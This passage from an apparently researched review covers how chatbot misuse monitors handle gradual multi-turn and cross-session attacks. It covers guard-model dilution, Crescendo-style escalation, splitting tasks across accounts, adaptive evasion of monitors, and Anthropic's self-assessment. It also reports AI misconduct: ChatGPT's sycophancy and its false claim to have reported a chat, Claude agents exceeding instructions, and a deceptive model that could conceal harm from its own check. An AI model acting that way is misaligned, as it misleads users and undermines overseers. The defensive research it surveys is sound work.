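- The last used a reference direction built from multi-turn conversations. The AUC went from 0.78 to 0.75, but with only 20 conversations of each kind, this difference could easily be chance.

### When the harm is only in the replies

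Sheta and colleagues read the successful Crescendo conversations to find out why they scored so low. The attackers rarely stated the harmful request. They began with a neutral question about history, fiction or policy, then narrowed the subject until the chatbot supplied the harmful content itself. Their messages were formal and polite, while many of the real chats were emotional or touched on sensitive subjects, which may have raised those chats' scores.

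A detector that reads only the user's messages has little to detect in such a conversation. Under the same restriction, Llama Guard 3 did even worse than GradSafe, with an AUC between 0.14 and 0.19 on the successful attacks. It caught none of them at a false-positive rate of 10%. The test is harsh because Llama Guard is designed to judge replies as well as prompts.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used Llama Guard to rate both sides of simulated conversations lasting about 100 turns. After 30 to 40 turns, Llama Guard rated the simulated user's messages safe about half the time or more. It rated the chatbot's replies safe less often, and the replies got worse towards the end. If only the latest message mattered, safer messages should have produced safer replies. The study suggests that a message that looks safe may still serve a harmful aim by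 referring to earlier turns.

### How harmless text hides a harmful passage

Dilution affects guard models as well as gradients. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid a harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 configurations of guard models. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall fell from 76.0% to 25.1%.

Guard models might handle long inputs badly, so the researchers also tested them on texts of the same lengths filled with copies of the harmful passage. On these texts, recall fell from 85.4% to 67.5%. By this comparison, length alone lowered recall by about 18 percentage points, and dilution lowered it by another 33.

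Few chats reach 32,000 words, but recall starts falling at much shorter lengths. When the harmless text came from real WildChat conversations, the average recall of six guard models was 68.7% at 256 words, 44.0% at about 2,000 and 27.3% at the full 32,000.

The attention mechanism seems to be the cause. A guard model calculates its verdict at the end of the input, and the weights it gives to all the earlier text must add up to 1, so harmless text reduces the weight left for a harmful passage. In the six models, the harmful passage's share fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the text grew. When Chen and colleagues let the models use only the harmful passage, recall on long texts rose from 47.8% to 70.2%.

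General-purpose models have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) asked models to pick out harmful sentences, and the models found fewer as the number of harmless sentences grew. They could still estimate roughly how much of the text was harmful.

The hidden passage in these tests is easier to detect than a gradual attack because it is harmful on its own. This matters for the obvious remedy of splitting the text into short pieces and raising an alarm if the guard model flags any of them. Chen and colleagues tried this with pieces of 64 to 512 words, choosing the size to suit each model and text length. The average F1 on their main test rose from 0.65 to 0.82, but the false-positive rate also rose, from 16.9% to 29.4%, because each extra piece is another chance for a false alarm.

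Splitting a long chat into parts can expose an openly harmful passage. It can't help with the refund customer, because it may separate "your second point" from the list that explains it. Shortening the text to avoid dilution leaves something close to a single-prompt filter, which has the weakness that whole-conversation defences are meant to fix.

### Lost turns and swayed judges

Where a passage appears also affects whether a guard model finds it. In the *LongGuard* tests on user prompts, the models did best with passages at the very beginning or end, where recall at 16,384 words was about 31 percentage points higher than in the middle. In a 40-turn chat, an attacker's preparations at turn ten would be a quarter of the way through, already in the region where recall is lower.

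Other detectors don't receive the early turns of a long conversation. The Zscaler detector keeps only the latest 24 turns, and its test results don't show how much this matters. The conversations that Hu and colleagues used had between 2 and 102 turns, with a median of 8, so most fitted completely.

A guard model can also read the right passage and still reach the wrong verdict because of the text around it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that look up documents and add them to the user's request. Five guard models judged 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages. Adding the passages changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. When the models judged replies instead, adding documents changed 8.4% of the verdicts.

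For most of the models, one document had nearly as much effect as ten, so dilution probably isn't the main reason. The passages were ordinary encyclopaedia text, not written to mislead a guard model. An attacker chooses half the words in a conversation and influences the other half, so they could probably change more verdicts than these passages did.

*LongGuard* reports a more extreme case, in a test that used long prompts filled with example exchanges in which a chatbot complies with harmful requests. A guard model called YuFeng-XGuard caught only 10.6% of these prompts. In 88.1% of cases it gave no valid verdict, because the examples had disrupted its output. The model caught all the prompts when Chen and colleagues split them into pieces.

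### A detector tuned to the wrong attacks

When scoring single messages, GradSafe had an AUC of 0.81 on human-written attacks and 0.50 on Crescendo, with the same chatbot and benign chats. Such drops are common. TurnGate's chemistry detector missed about half of the cybersecurity attacks, and training a chatbot on ActorAttack conversations did nothing to protect it against X-Teaming.

In the *Conf-Guard* tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the guard model WildGuard let through 62.9% of the attacks written by people and 13.0% of those written by Gemini. Both figures are for thresholds that stopped 5% of benign conversations. The benign conversations differed between the two tests, so the attacks may account for only part of the gap.

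A detector can do well on a familiar attack by learning to recognise its format rather than the harmful request it contains. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, by researchers at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes tests of commercial and open-source detectors on single prompts in early 2025. One product, LLM Guard, did well against some sophisticated attacks but caught none of the harmful requests written in certain simple encodings. Most of the specialised detectors flagged anything inside a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, and often missed dangerous questions asked plainly.

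Gradual attacks make this kind of learning particularly unreliable because they have few fixed features. Unlike a jailbreak template, which has recognisable wording, a gradual attack made up of questions about refunds looks like an ordinary conversation about refunds.

### Would a better reader solve the problem?

Many of these failures come from small models, or from detectors that receive only the user's messages. A more capable model with access to the replies might avoid them, and several results support this.

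In the *Conf-Guard* tests on human-written attacks, GPT-4.1 missed 47.2% of attacks when it judged the user's messages and 28.1% when it judged the chatbot's replies. It stopped 13.5% of the benign conversations each time. The two tests use different definitions of a miss, but the researchers had told the chatbot to comply, so its refusals should distort this comparison less than usual. The best version of Conf-Guard also missed fewer attacks when it judged replies, 47.2% compared with 58.4%, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

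More capable models are also less affected by dilution. In *LongGuard*, WildGuard's recall fell from 86.4% on the shortest texts to 0.1% on the longest, while recall for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. In the CeSIA tests, general-purpose models with a one-line instruction to classify a prompt as harmful or benign did better than the specialised detectors.

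The largest gains come from a method in Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). Claude assesses each conversation immediately after replying, so it judges both the user's messages and its own replies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they leave out any attack that both missed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026) that the method's recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest.

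O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the judge is the same model that just answered. If an attacker's framing led it to comply, that framing may also lead it to judge that nothing is wrong. A separate guard model may understand less, but it hasn't taken part in the conversation.

The CeSIA tests partly answer this objection. Models often answered questions they had correctly classified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than half the time for Mistral Large. So a model that complies may still be able to recognise the harm. But the researchers asked for the classification separately, without a long conversation leading up to it, so the tests don't show whether an attacker's framing would also affect the classification.

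A capable model with access to the whole conversation can still misjudge it. She and colleagues found that more reasoning, or an instruction to allow for the added documents, made only a marginal difference to the changed verdicts. In the TurnGate tests, GPT-5.2 missed most of the attacks even when it saw the whole conversation, perhaps partly because it was asked only about the latest reply.

### Attackers who adapt

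Most of these tests use attacks that are not designed to evade the detector. Sheta and colleagues explicitly excluded attackers who try to lower the GradSafe score, so their results, though already poor, may still overstate how well it detects attacks.

In most of the available tests, defences perform much worse against attackers who adapt. TurnGate let most requests through once an attacker had several rounds to respond to its blocks. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested guard models against software that revises its prompts using the models' feedback. One such attack got past Meta's Prompt Guard 93% of the time, though some of those prompts would presumably have passed without revision.

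Anthropic's self-assessment labelled conversations very well but was much weaker as a live block. According to 凤凰网, it reduced the attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can see which message triggered a block and then try something else.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on single prompts. Its defence compares each prompt with a database of known jailbreaks and analyses it in other ways. When software replaced words to make the prompts look less like the database, the comparison missed more of them, but the defence as a whole detected slightly more than before. The replacements targeted only the database comparison, though, so an attacker who could test prompts against the complete system might do better.

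Repeated attempts also change how much protection a given recall provides. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks, and an attacker makes ten independent attempts. If the detector blocks attacks in real time, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it silently records flags instead, the company needs only one flag to notice the account, and the chance that all ten attempts escape is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attack that escapes once will probably escape again, so the difference is smaller in practice.

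Attackers also can't learn from silent flags. But the flags don't stop the chatbot from answering, and they are much less useful if an attacker spreads the attempts over several accounts.

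## What if the attack is spread over several conversations?

If the refund customer asks each of the five questions in a new chat, CUSUM starts from zero each time. With the invented scores from earlier, it never rises above 0.20, although the same messages in one conversation reached 0.50. The small disadvantage for the customer is that the last question has to spell out more of what they want, because a new chat contains no list for "your second point" to refer to.

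A conversation is an arbitrary unit for a defence to score, because the user keeps every answer after the chat ends. An attacker can open a new chat, switch to another account or another company's chatbot, or use a program to divide the work among several AI agents that each see only their own part.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested how much the boundary between conversations matters by giving nine models the same divided tasks in three ways. They counted an attack as successful if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when one message contained all the parts, 26% when the parts came in successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. The tasks covered only two kinds of harm, and for some models, including GPT-5.4, dividing the task made no meaningful difference.

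### The 2025 benchmark on covert misuse

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence can't detect a task split across contexts unless it has memory across them. One of its examples is a group who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They asked a chatbot for cover letters and interview answers, as honest applicants do. No single request was evidence of fraud, so the company running the chatbot had to compare many of them.

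Their benchmark measures both how much a divided task helps an attacker and how hard it is to detect. It assumes that the attacker has a weak model that never refuses, and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model divides the task, the strong model answers the parts, and the weak model combines the answers. The benefit to the attacker, called misuse uplift, is

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

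This measure requires questions that weak models can't answer and safety-trained models refuse. Existing tests often lacked such questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used misuse dataset, so a defence had nothing to detect. The researchers generated thousands of harder questions and kept 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, plus a smaller set on cybersecurity.

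GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and dividing the questions raised it to 50.6%. But the uplift depends on the gap between the two models. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, answered 73% correctly on its own, and help from GPT-5 added nothing.

To measure detection, the researchers labelled the parts of refused questions as harmful and the parts of ordinary WMDP questions, which are also technical, as benign. Llama Guard 3, judging one prompt at a time, had an AUC of 0.60 on divided questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the data raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

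They then simulated users with 10 to 400 queries each. A defence that reads only a user's latest queries works when most of them are harmful, but harmless queries soon push the harmful ones out of its window. The researchers' alternative scores every query and keeps each user's 30 most suspicious ones, however old they are. A model then reads these together and decides whether to block the user.

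| Model | AUC without memory | AUC with the 30 most suspicious queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained for the task | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger general-purpose model gained much more from the memory, probably because it was better at working out how the queries fit together.

Even with memory, most flags were false. When one query in 1,000 was harmful and the threshold caught 90% of the harmful cases, precision was 13.9% with memory and 0.3% without it. Part of this difference may come from counting users in the version with memory and single queries in the version without it. The paper lists a "false-positive rate" of 86.1% for the version with memory, but this is the share of flags that were wrong. The share of honest users it flagged could be much lower.

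### What should the memory keep?

A defence that reads every session can still miss an attack spread across them. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a model that judged each session separately with one that read every message from every session in order. Both lost about half of their recall when the signs of an attack were visible only across sessions, even though the full log fitted easily into the model's input. A memory limited to the 50 most suspicious fragments lost less recall. The benchmark has only 54 scenarios in each of its two sets, and the paper tested only one family of models, but the result fits the evidence on dilution within a single conversation.

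Ranking messages by suspicion has a weakness of its own, because a harmless-looking answer may matter only once the user has obtained another one weeks later. Isak and Dressman's detector, also called Magnet, therefore keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the components that a harmful project needs. After each session, a language model reads the chatbot's output and marks the components it supplied, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the results for the separate sessions, the user's inventory is

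V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

A component stays in the inventory once any session has supplied it. Harmless sessions can't dilute the inventory, and repeated requests for the same component add nothing. The detector raises an alarm when the inventory contains a chosen share of the components for any one project.

On 336 scenarios, judging sessions separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, a ranked memory of 20 messages caught 72.0% and Magnet caught 75.0%, all with a precision of about 95%. Most of the gain therefore came from having a memory at all, and the checklist added little. Magnet can't detect a project that no expert has broken down in advance. Because its marks never expire, a chemistry teacher or security engineer could fill an inventory over years of honest work.

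### Linking requests across accounts as they arrive

A monitor that remembers each account's requests separately is little use against an attacker who has ten accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) therefore links requests by their content. Its main example comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations in 2025. The group's software divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

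The researchers' monitor, published in May 2026, tries to do this while the requests are still coming in:

1. A standard monitor reads the new request with its own conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The software converts this text into an embedding and compares it with the centre of each existing cluster, a group of similar requests from any account. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if nothing is close enough.
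3. Each cluster stores its most suspicious texts, with their scores and session identifiers but without duplicates.
4. If the new request looks suspicious, or the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold, a cross-context monitor reads the request alongside the cluster's most suspicious texts. It then allows or refuses the request.

The last step applies a form of accumulated scoring to a group of related requests instead of one conversation. The cross-context monitor is instructed to treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

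Clustering reduces the number of comparisons the software makes for each new request. With 100,000 stored transcripts in 2,000 clusters, for example, it makes 2,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. About 99% of requests took little longer than with the standard monitor alone, while the rest had to wait for the cross-context monitor. However, the standard monitor still has to run on every request, and the stored data grows with the number of clusters.

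In the main test, the researchers divided tasks from cybersecurity competitions among agents with separate contexts, then hid the resulting conversations among records of ordinary coding and web agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
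| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

To catch 85% of the attacks in the heavier traffic, the standard monitor had to interrupt about twice as many honest conversations as the cross-context monitor. But the cross-context monitor's rate of 4.30% is still high. In a stream of 27,200 benign conversations and 272 harmful ones, about 1,170 honest conversations would get at least one refusal. The benign records also came mostly from ordinary software and web tasks, so they provide little evidence about how the monitor would treat honest security researchers. Its instructions include a warning that its policy can block legitimate defensive work.

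The monitor with clusters also caught attacks earlier. At the 85% setting, its detection delay was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of the attacks. These figures seem to be for the slowest detections, not averages. The difference is partly due to the higher recall, because the researchers gave each missed attack a delay equal to its full length. As with alarms in a single transcript, an attacker may have what they need before the refusal comes, and they can continue from other accounts after one is refused.

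Six testers with full access to the monitor's internal scores then spent two months trying to get past it. They found that requests for parts of the same task could land in neighbouring clusters if their vocabulary differed, which delayed the review. Ambiguous texts also stayed in the memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues let a request draw on several related clusters and limited which texts reach the cross-context monitor.

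The tests also gave evidence that memory across sessions improves detection in a way that a longer transcript doesn't. The rate at which the monitor flagged harmful requests kept rising as related activity accumulated in other sessions, but within a single conversation it rose early and then levelled off. Memory across sessions even helped the monitor catch ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under different user IDs.

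### Identity, retention and similarity search

The simplest link between two conversations is a shared account. An attacker can open more accounts, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that each one takes effort and may need new payment details, and that frequent switching between accounts can look unusual. Isak and Dressman suggest looking into payment methods, device fingerprints and internet addresses as links that are harder to avoid. But an internet address can also link everyone in an office or university, and no company can see what a user asks a competitor's chatbot.

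The monitor must also keep its records for as long as an attack might last. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that storing and searching people's past conversations raises problems of privacy, consent and access. Magnet's checklist reveals less than stored messages do, but a note that someone has obtained half the components of a weapon can still harm that person if it is wrong or leaks.

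Linking conversations by content requires a search that matches messages by goal, but ordinary embeddings mostly match them by subject. Questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration differ in subject but may all belong to one robot project. Liao and colleagues trained a small embedding model to place questions with the same goal close together. When they mixed the parts of divided tasks into 50,000 real messages from WildChat, the closest match to a given part came from the same task 95.7% of the time.

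Similar questions with different goals caused much more trouble than the number of messages. Adding five such questions for each part lowered the figure to 77.2%. In the hardest test, which also added complete competing tasks, the five embedding models found a correct closest match for only 51.3% to 62.2% of the harmful parts. For the rest, the closest match belonged to another project.

### Innocent users who look like a group

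If the shop's deliveries run late one week, dozens of honest customers may ask about refunds, delays and managers' approval, and between them they could easily ask all of the refund customer's questions. A monitor that groups requests by subject might treat these as a single attack split across conversations and refuse to answer someone because of what strangers had asked. That person couldn't clear up the misunderstanding, because they couldn't see the other messages.

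Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied this problem in a different setting, where many accounts collect a model's answers to train a copy of it. Honest users' activity can also look coordinated, for example when students have the same homework or a company runs a test from several accounts. A detector can therefore spot a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week. When 3 or 10 accounts worked through a standard set of maths questions for a legitimate test, one detector raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it did for copying.

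The paper includes a proof that some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose that an honest group whose requests are statistically identical to the attackers' appears in a share π of weeks, and that the operator tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks. Then

chance of detecting the campaign ≤ α ÷ π

If such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the operator accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, a detector that relies on the requests alone can catch at most 10% of the campaigns.

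Linking sessions gets even harder at scale, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of sessions. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) describes a method for finding pairs of sessions that belong to the same campaign. Among the 1,999,000 possible pairs from 2,000 sessions, only 1,728 were real links. Despite an AUC of 0.818, only 2 of the 20 pairs that the method ranked highest were correct.

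Khilar found no usable detector when the attackers controlled 2.5% of the accounts or fewer, and their share on a large service would probably be far smaller. The requests were much more useful for finding attackers when other evidence had already exposed part of the campaign. Starting from 30% of the attackers' accounts, a search for similar behaviour recovered 96% to 100% of them. But the test assumed that the investigator knew the campaign's size and had an ideal threshold.

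## What do AI companies run, and what has it caught or missed?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess its own conversations for misuse, a method it calls self-assessment and published in October. The auditor runs on real traffic, whereas academic researchers mostly test their transcript auditors on staged attacks.

### How Claude assesses a conversation

After each reply, the software adds a short hidden instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. According to Zhang and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, Claude responds with a compact record of whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request and, if so, what kind of harm. The record also includes a priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation of the assessment. The user sees neither the instruction nor the record, and the software leaves both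 out of the rest of the conversation.

The Chinese-language article *难怪Claude突然封号！* (新智元, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's examples. A user says a company is testing its own defences and asks for a program that encrypts a folder. Claude writes it. The user then asks for changes that turn the program into ransomware, and Claude complies. The hidden assessment labels the conversation as ransomware development, records that Claude did not refuse, and gives it a priority of 10, the highest. In another example, Claude refuses a harmful request, but the assessment still gives the conversation a priority of 5.

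### Why it costs so little

Self-assessment relies on caching. When Claude finishes a reply, its intermediate results for the whole conversation are still in memory, so the software only has to process the self-assessment instruction and generate the assessment.

In the earlier example of a 40-turn conversation with 300 tokens per turn, an auditor that re-reads everything after each of the 20 replies processes 126,000 tokens. Self-assessment would process 600 new tokens if each hidden instruction had 20 tokens and each assessment 10. This would greatly reduce computation, though by less than the token counts suggest, because the new tokens still have to attend to the stored text. AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026) reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run Claude, while some separate classifiers take nearly a quarter of a system's computing power.

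The saving depends on Claude being its own judge, because the stored results can only be used by the model that produced them. A different model would have to start from the beginning. The instruction also has to be short, because adding Anthropic's full safety policies after every reply would use up much of the saving. Claude therefore has to learn the policies in training.

### Two stages of training

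In the first stage, Anthropic used a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the teacher, giving it the full policies and having it produce model assessments. According to 新智元, the training conversations paired real violations with harmless requests that a classifier might confuse with them. One pair contrasts someone scanning a hospital's network with a student asking how a type of security flaw works. Anthropic also included several languages and disguised text.

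Many of these conversations show Claude complying with a harmful request, because the assessor has to recognise such cases. Ordinary training on them could teach Claude to comply more often. Anthropic therefore calculated the training error only on the assessment. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's assessment, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −Σ log P(aₖ | conversation, instruction, a₁ … aₖ₋₁)

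The harmful request and Claude's reply appear only as input, so training makes the correct assessment more likely without directly making the harmful reply more likely.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. AI寒武纪 lists six things that earned a reward: a valid format, the correct decision on whether there was a violation, the right category, the right subcategory, a correct statement of whether Claude had refused, and a priority close to the teacher's.

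Anthropic also tested whether Claude had only memorised the categories. It removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested the resulting model on the removed subject. Recall hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% or higher. TurnGate's chemistry detector did much worse, missing half of the cybersecurity attacks. But Claude is a far more capable model and had probably learned what fraud is long before this training.

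### How much it catches

The earlier detection rates for Claude Fable 5 were 78% for potentially harmful conversations and 94% for high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. According to 新智元, high-priority conversations are those that score 7 or more.

The stronger classifier that set the standard for these figures is a language model with detailed instructions. If it misses an attack that Claude catches, the test counts Claude's correct flag as a false alarm. A gradual attack that looks innocent to every current model would not lower the 78%. Claude also learned its judgements from a teacher that was another Claude model, and it may miss the same attacks.

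Anthropic also compared four sizes of model, again at a false-positive rate of 1%. 新智元 gives these results:

| Model size | Recall |
|---|---|
| Extra small | about 16% |
| Small | 44% |
| Medium | 53% |
| Large | 96% |

Most of the improvement comes at the last step. This supports the view that misuse detection depends on a model's general ability, and suggests that a company can't get the same protection by using self-assessment on its cheapest model. The 96% is hard to compare with Fable 5's 78%, because the 78% comes from a sample of real traffic and the 96% may come from an easier test.

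### Why Anthropic doesn't use it to block replies

In a test with 24 tasks, live blocking reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, or from 19 successes to 13. When the software recorded its flags silently, it caught 21 of the 24 attempts, according to 新智元. A test this small gives only a rough idea of either effect.

In the ransomware example, the user already has the program by the time Claude gives the conversation a priority of 10. A silent flag can therefore only help Anthropic stop the user's next project and perhaps warn possible victims.

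Every night, the software groups the day's flags by customer organisation and sends the most worrying organisations to a team of human reviewers. This is accumulated scoring at the customer level. Just as a plain sum flags long harmless conversations, it can flag harmless organisations that have many conversations. Suppose reviewers look at any organisation with five flags in a day, and 1% of honest conversations are flagged, independently of one another. An honest organisation with 100 conversations that day has only about a 0.3% chance of reaching five flags, but one with 1,000 has a 97% chance. To avoid this, the software would have to adjust for traffic or count only high-priority flags. AI寒武纪 mentions accounts with several high-risk flags in one day, which suggests that Anthropic does at least the second.

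False alarms also cluster by customer. A security company whose staff study malware all day could produce dozens. An administrator there can add a note naming the system under study to the hidden instruction. Claude then accepts work on that system but still flags attacks on others. This worked very well in Anthropic's tests, but somebody has to check that the customer has permission to work on the system.

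### What self-assessment has found

AI寒武纪 reports that the method found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer whose software used Claude. Anthropic passed the evidence to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. In September 2026 the method also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate scams in which criminals gain a victim's trust before taking their money.

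According to 新智元, more than half of the organisations that self-assessment identified had triggered no other alarm in the previous month. About a third of the flags concerned behaviour that Anthropic's existing categories didn't cover. Some were for attempts to copy Claude by collecting its reasoning. Others were for cases where Claude had exceeded a user's instructions while working as an agent.

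These cases show that the check can catch misuse that Anthropic's other tools miss. They are weaker evidence on gradual attacks. A customer who sends 100,000 requests involving child abuse may be asking quite openly, in which case it is surprising that no other tool detected them. The scam is more relevant here, because a script that sends messages can look like ordinary programming until one knows what the messages are for.

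The published results also leave out how many of the organisations turned out to be innocent. Outsiders can't check this themselves because, as *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* points out, they have no access to the leading companies' monitoring systems. The paper recommends testing these systems separately from the chatbots.

### Can a model judge its own conversation?

Anthropic's researchers partly share O'Shei's objection to a model judging itself. According to 新智元, they acknowledge that a model may be lenient about what it has just done, and that the answering model and the assessing model could in effect collude.

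Training partly addresses this problem. Claude learned from many conversations in which it had complied and the correct assessment was still a violation, so it has practice in contradicting its own reply. The ransomware example shows that this can work. The flags on Claude's own unauthorised actions are stronger evidence, because the model reported something it had done on its own initiative.

An attacker who knows about the hidden instruction could still write messages meant to skew the assessment, for instance by establishing early on that any later safety question is part of a game. AI寒武纪 notes that a model that had learned to deceive could also give a harmful reply and then report no problem. Silent flags make the attacker's messages harder to develop, because the attacker never learns whether they worked, but they don't help against a deceptive model.

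It seems sensible, as O'Shei suggests, for a company that builds on Claude to keep the self-assessment for subtle cases that unfold over several turns, and to add limits in ordinary software, where no conversation can change them. The shop could set its refund limits there instead of in the system prompt.

### Gradual harm without an attacker

A conversation can also become dangerous when nobody is trying to misuse the chatbot. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no background in advanced mathematics, spent about three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery that threatened the security of the internet. ChatGPT kept assuring him the discovery was real. Brooks was worried and asked many times whether he was deluded, so a filter looking for hostile users would have had no reason to flag him.

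Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts, which are more than a million words long, and published an analysis in October 2025. He applied classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and released earlier that year. These detect patterns in how a chatbot treats its user. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's replies showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special.

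No single reply of this kind breaks a rule, and agreeing with a user is often correct. The evidence is in the repetition, so a running score suits this problem. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of replies in ordinary conversations. A CUSUM score with an allowance of 0.30 adds 0.70 for each flagged reply and subtracts 0.30 for each unflagged one. If 85% of replies are flagged, the total rises by an average of 0.55 per reply and reaches about 11 after 20 replies. In an ordinary conversation, the rises and falls roughly cancel out.

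The real margin may be much smaller. OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update weeks before because it flattered users too much, so the classifiers might also have flagged a large share of other people's conversations. Adler's percentages show that the signal was present and that OpenAI had tools that could measure it. Determining whether those tools could have picked out Brooks would require their results on a large sample of ordinary chats.

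In this case, a detector that reads only the user's messages, as DeepContext does, would have missed nearly all of Adler's evidence, which is in ChatGPT's replies. For example, ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it had no means of doing.

OpenAI has since worked on both distress and violence. Its *Update on mental health related work* describes new evaluation methods that simulate long conversations, and a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact who can be told when the user may need support. In *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, is more worrying. It said it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise such patterns, but gave no figures.

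### OpenAI's use of recent chats

A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had increased the pressure on OpenAI. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a Mother Jones investigation found the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months and received specific advice. If so, the warning signs were spread over far more text than a single-prompt filter examines.

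OpenAI announced new measures on 30 October 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes point by point. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information the user could misuse. It will also be able to end a conversation when the user seems preoccupied with violence or seriously hurting someone. OpenAI may pause an account after several such endings, and it bans accounts it finds have broken its rules on violence.

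This sequence uses mild responses for weak suspicions and severe ones for stronger evidence. A user who has been writing angrily about a former employer might get a less detailed answer to a question about building security but keep their account. When a detector is unsure, this approach has lower expected losses, as calculated earlier. Suspicion also carries over from one conversation to the next, so the user can no longer clear it by opening a new chat.

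OpenAI doesn't define a warning sign or say how recent a chat must be to count. A patient person can wait out a one-day period, but with a one-year period, someone who once wrote a violent short story may keep getting cautious answers without knowing why. OpenAI also hasn't said how many chats its software has ended or how often it was wrong. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI describes recognising warning signs reliably as work in progress.

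Two of the other measures don't rely on detection. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence. Users can't get around a fixed limit like this with a plausible story, but it restricts a historian as much as a would-be attacker. OpenAI seems to have concluded that for some subjects it can't tell the two apart well enough.

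### Who keeps the conversation?

A check that works over days or weeks needs records of conversations, but many businesses have a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't store theirs. 新智元 reports that such an agreement is the only way to opt out of self-assessment. Without records, the check can miss an attacker who spreads requests over many sessions, whether they work inside the business or have stolen its access.

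Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps records in the customer's own cloud storage and runs automated monitoring there. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November and is meant to find misuse spread over many requests. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* adds that some data will still be analysed where there is "substantial evidence" of misuse.

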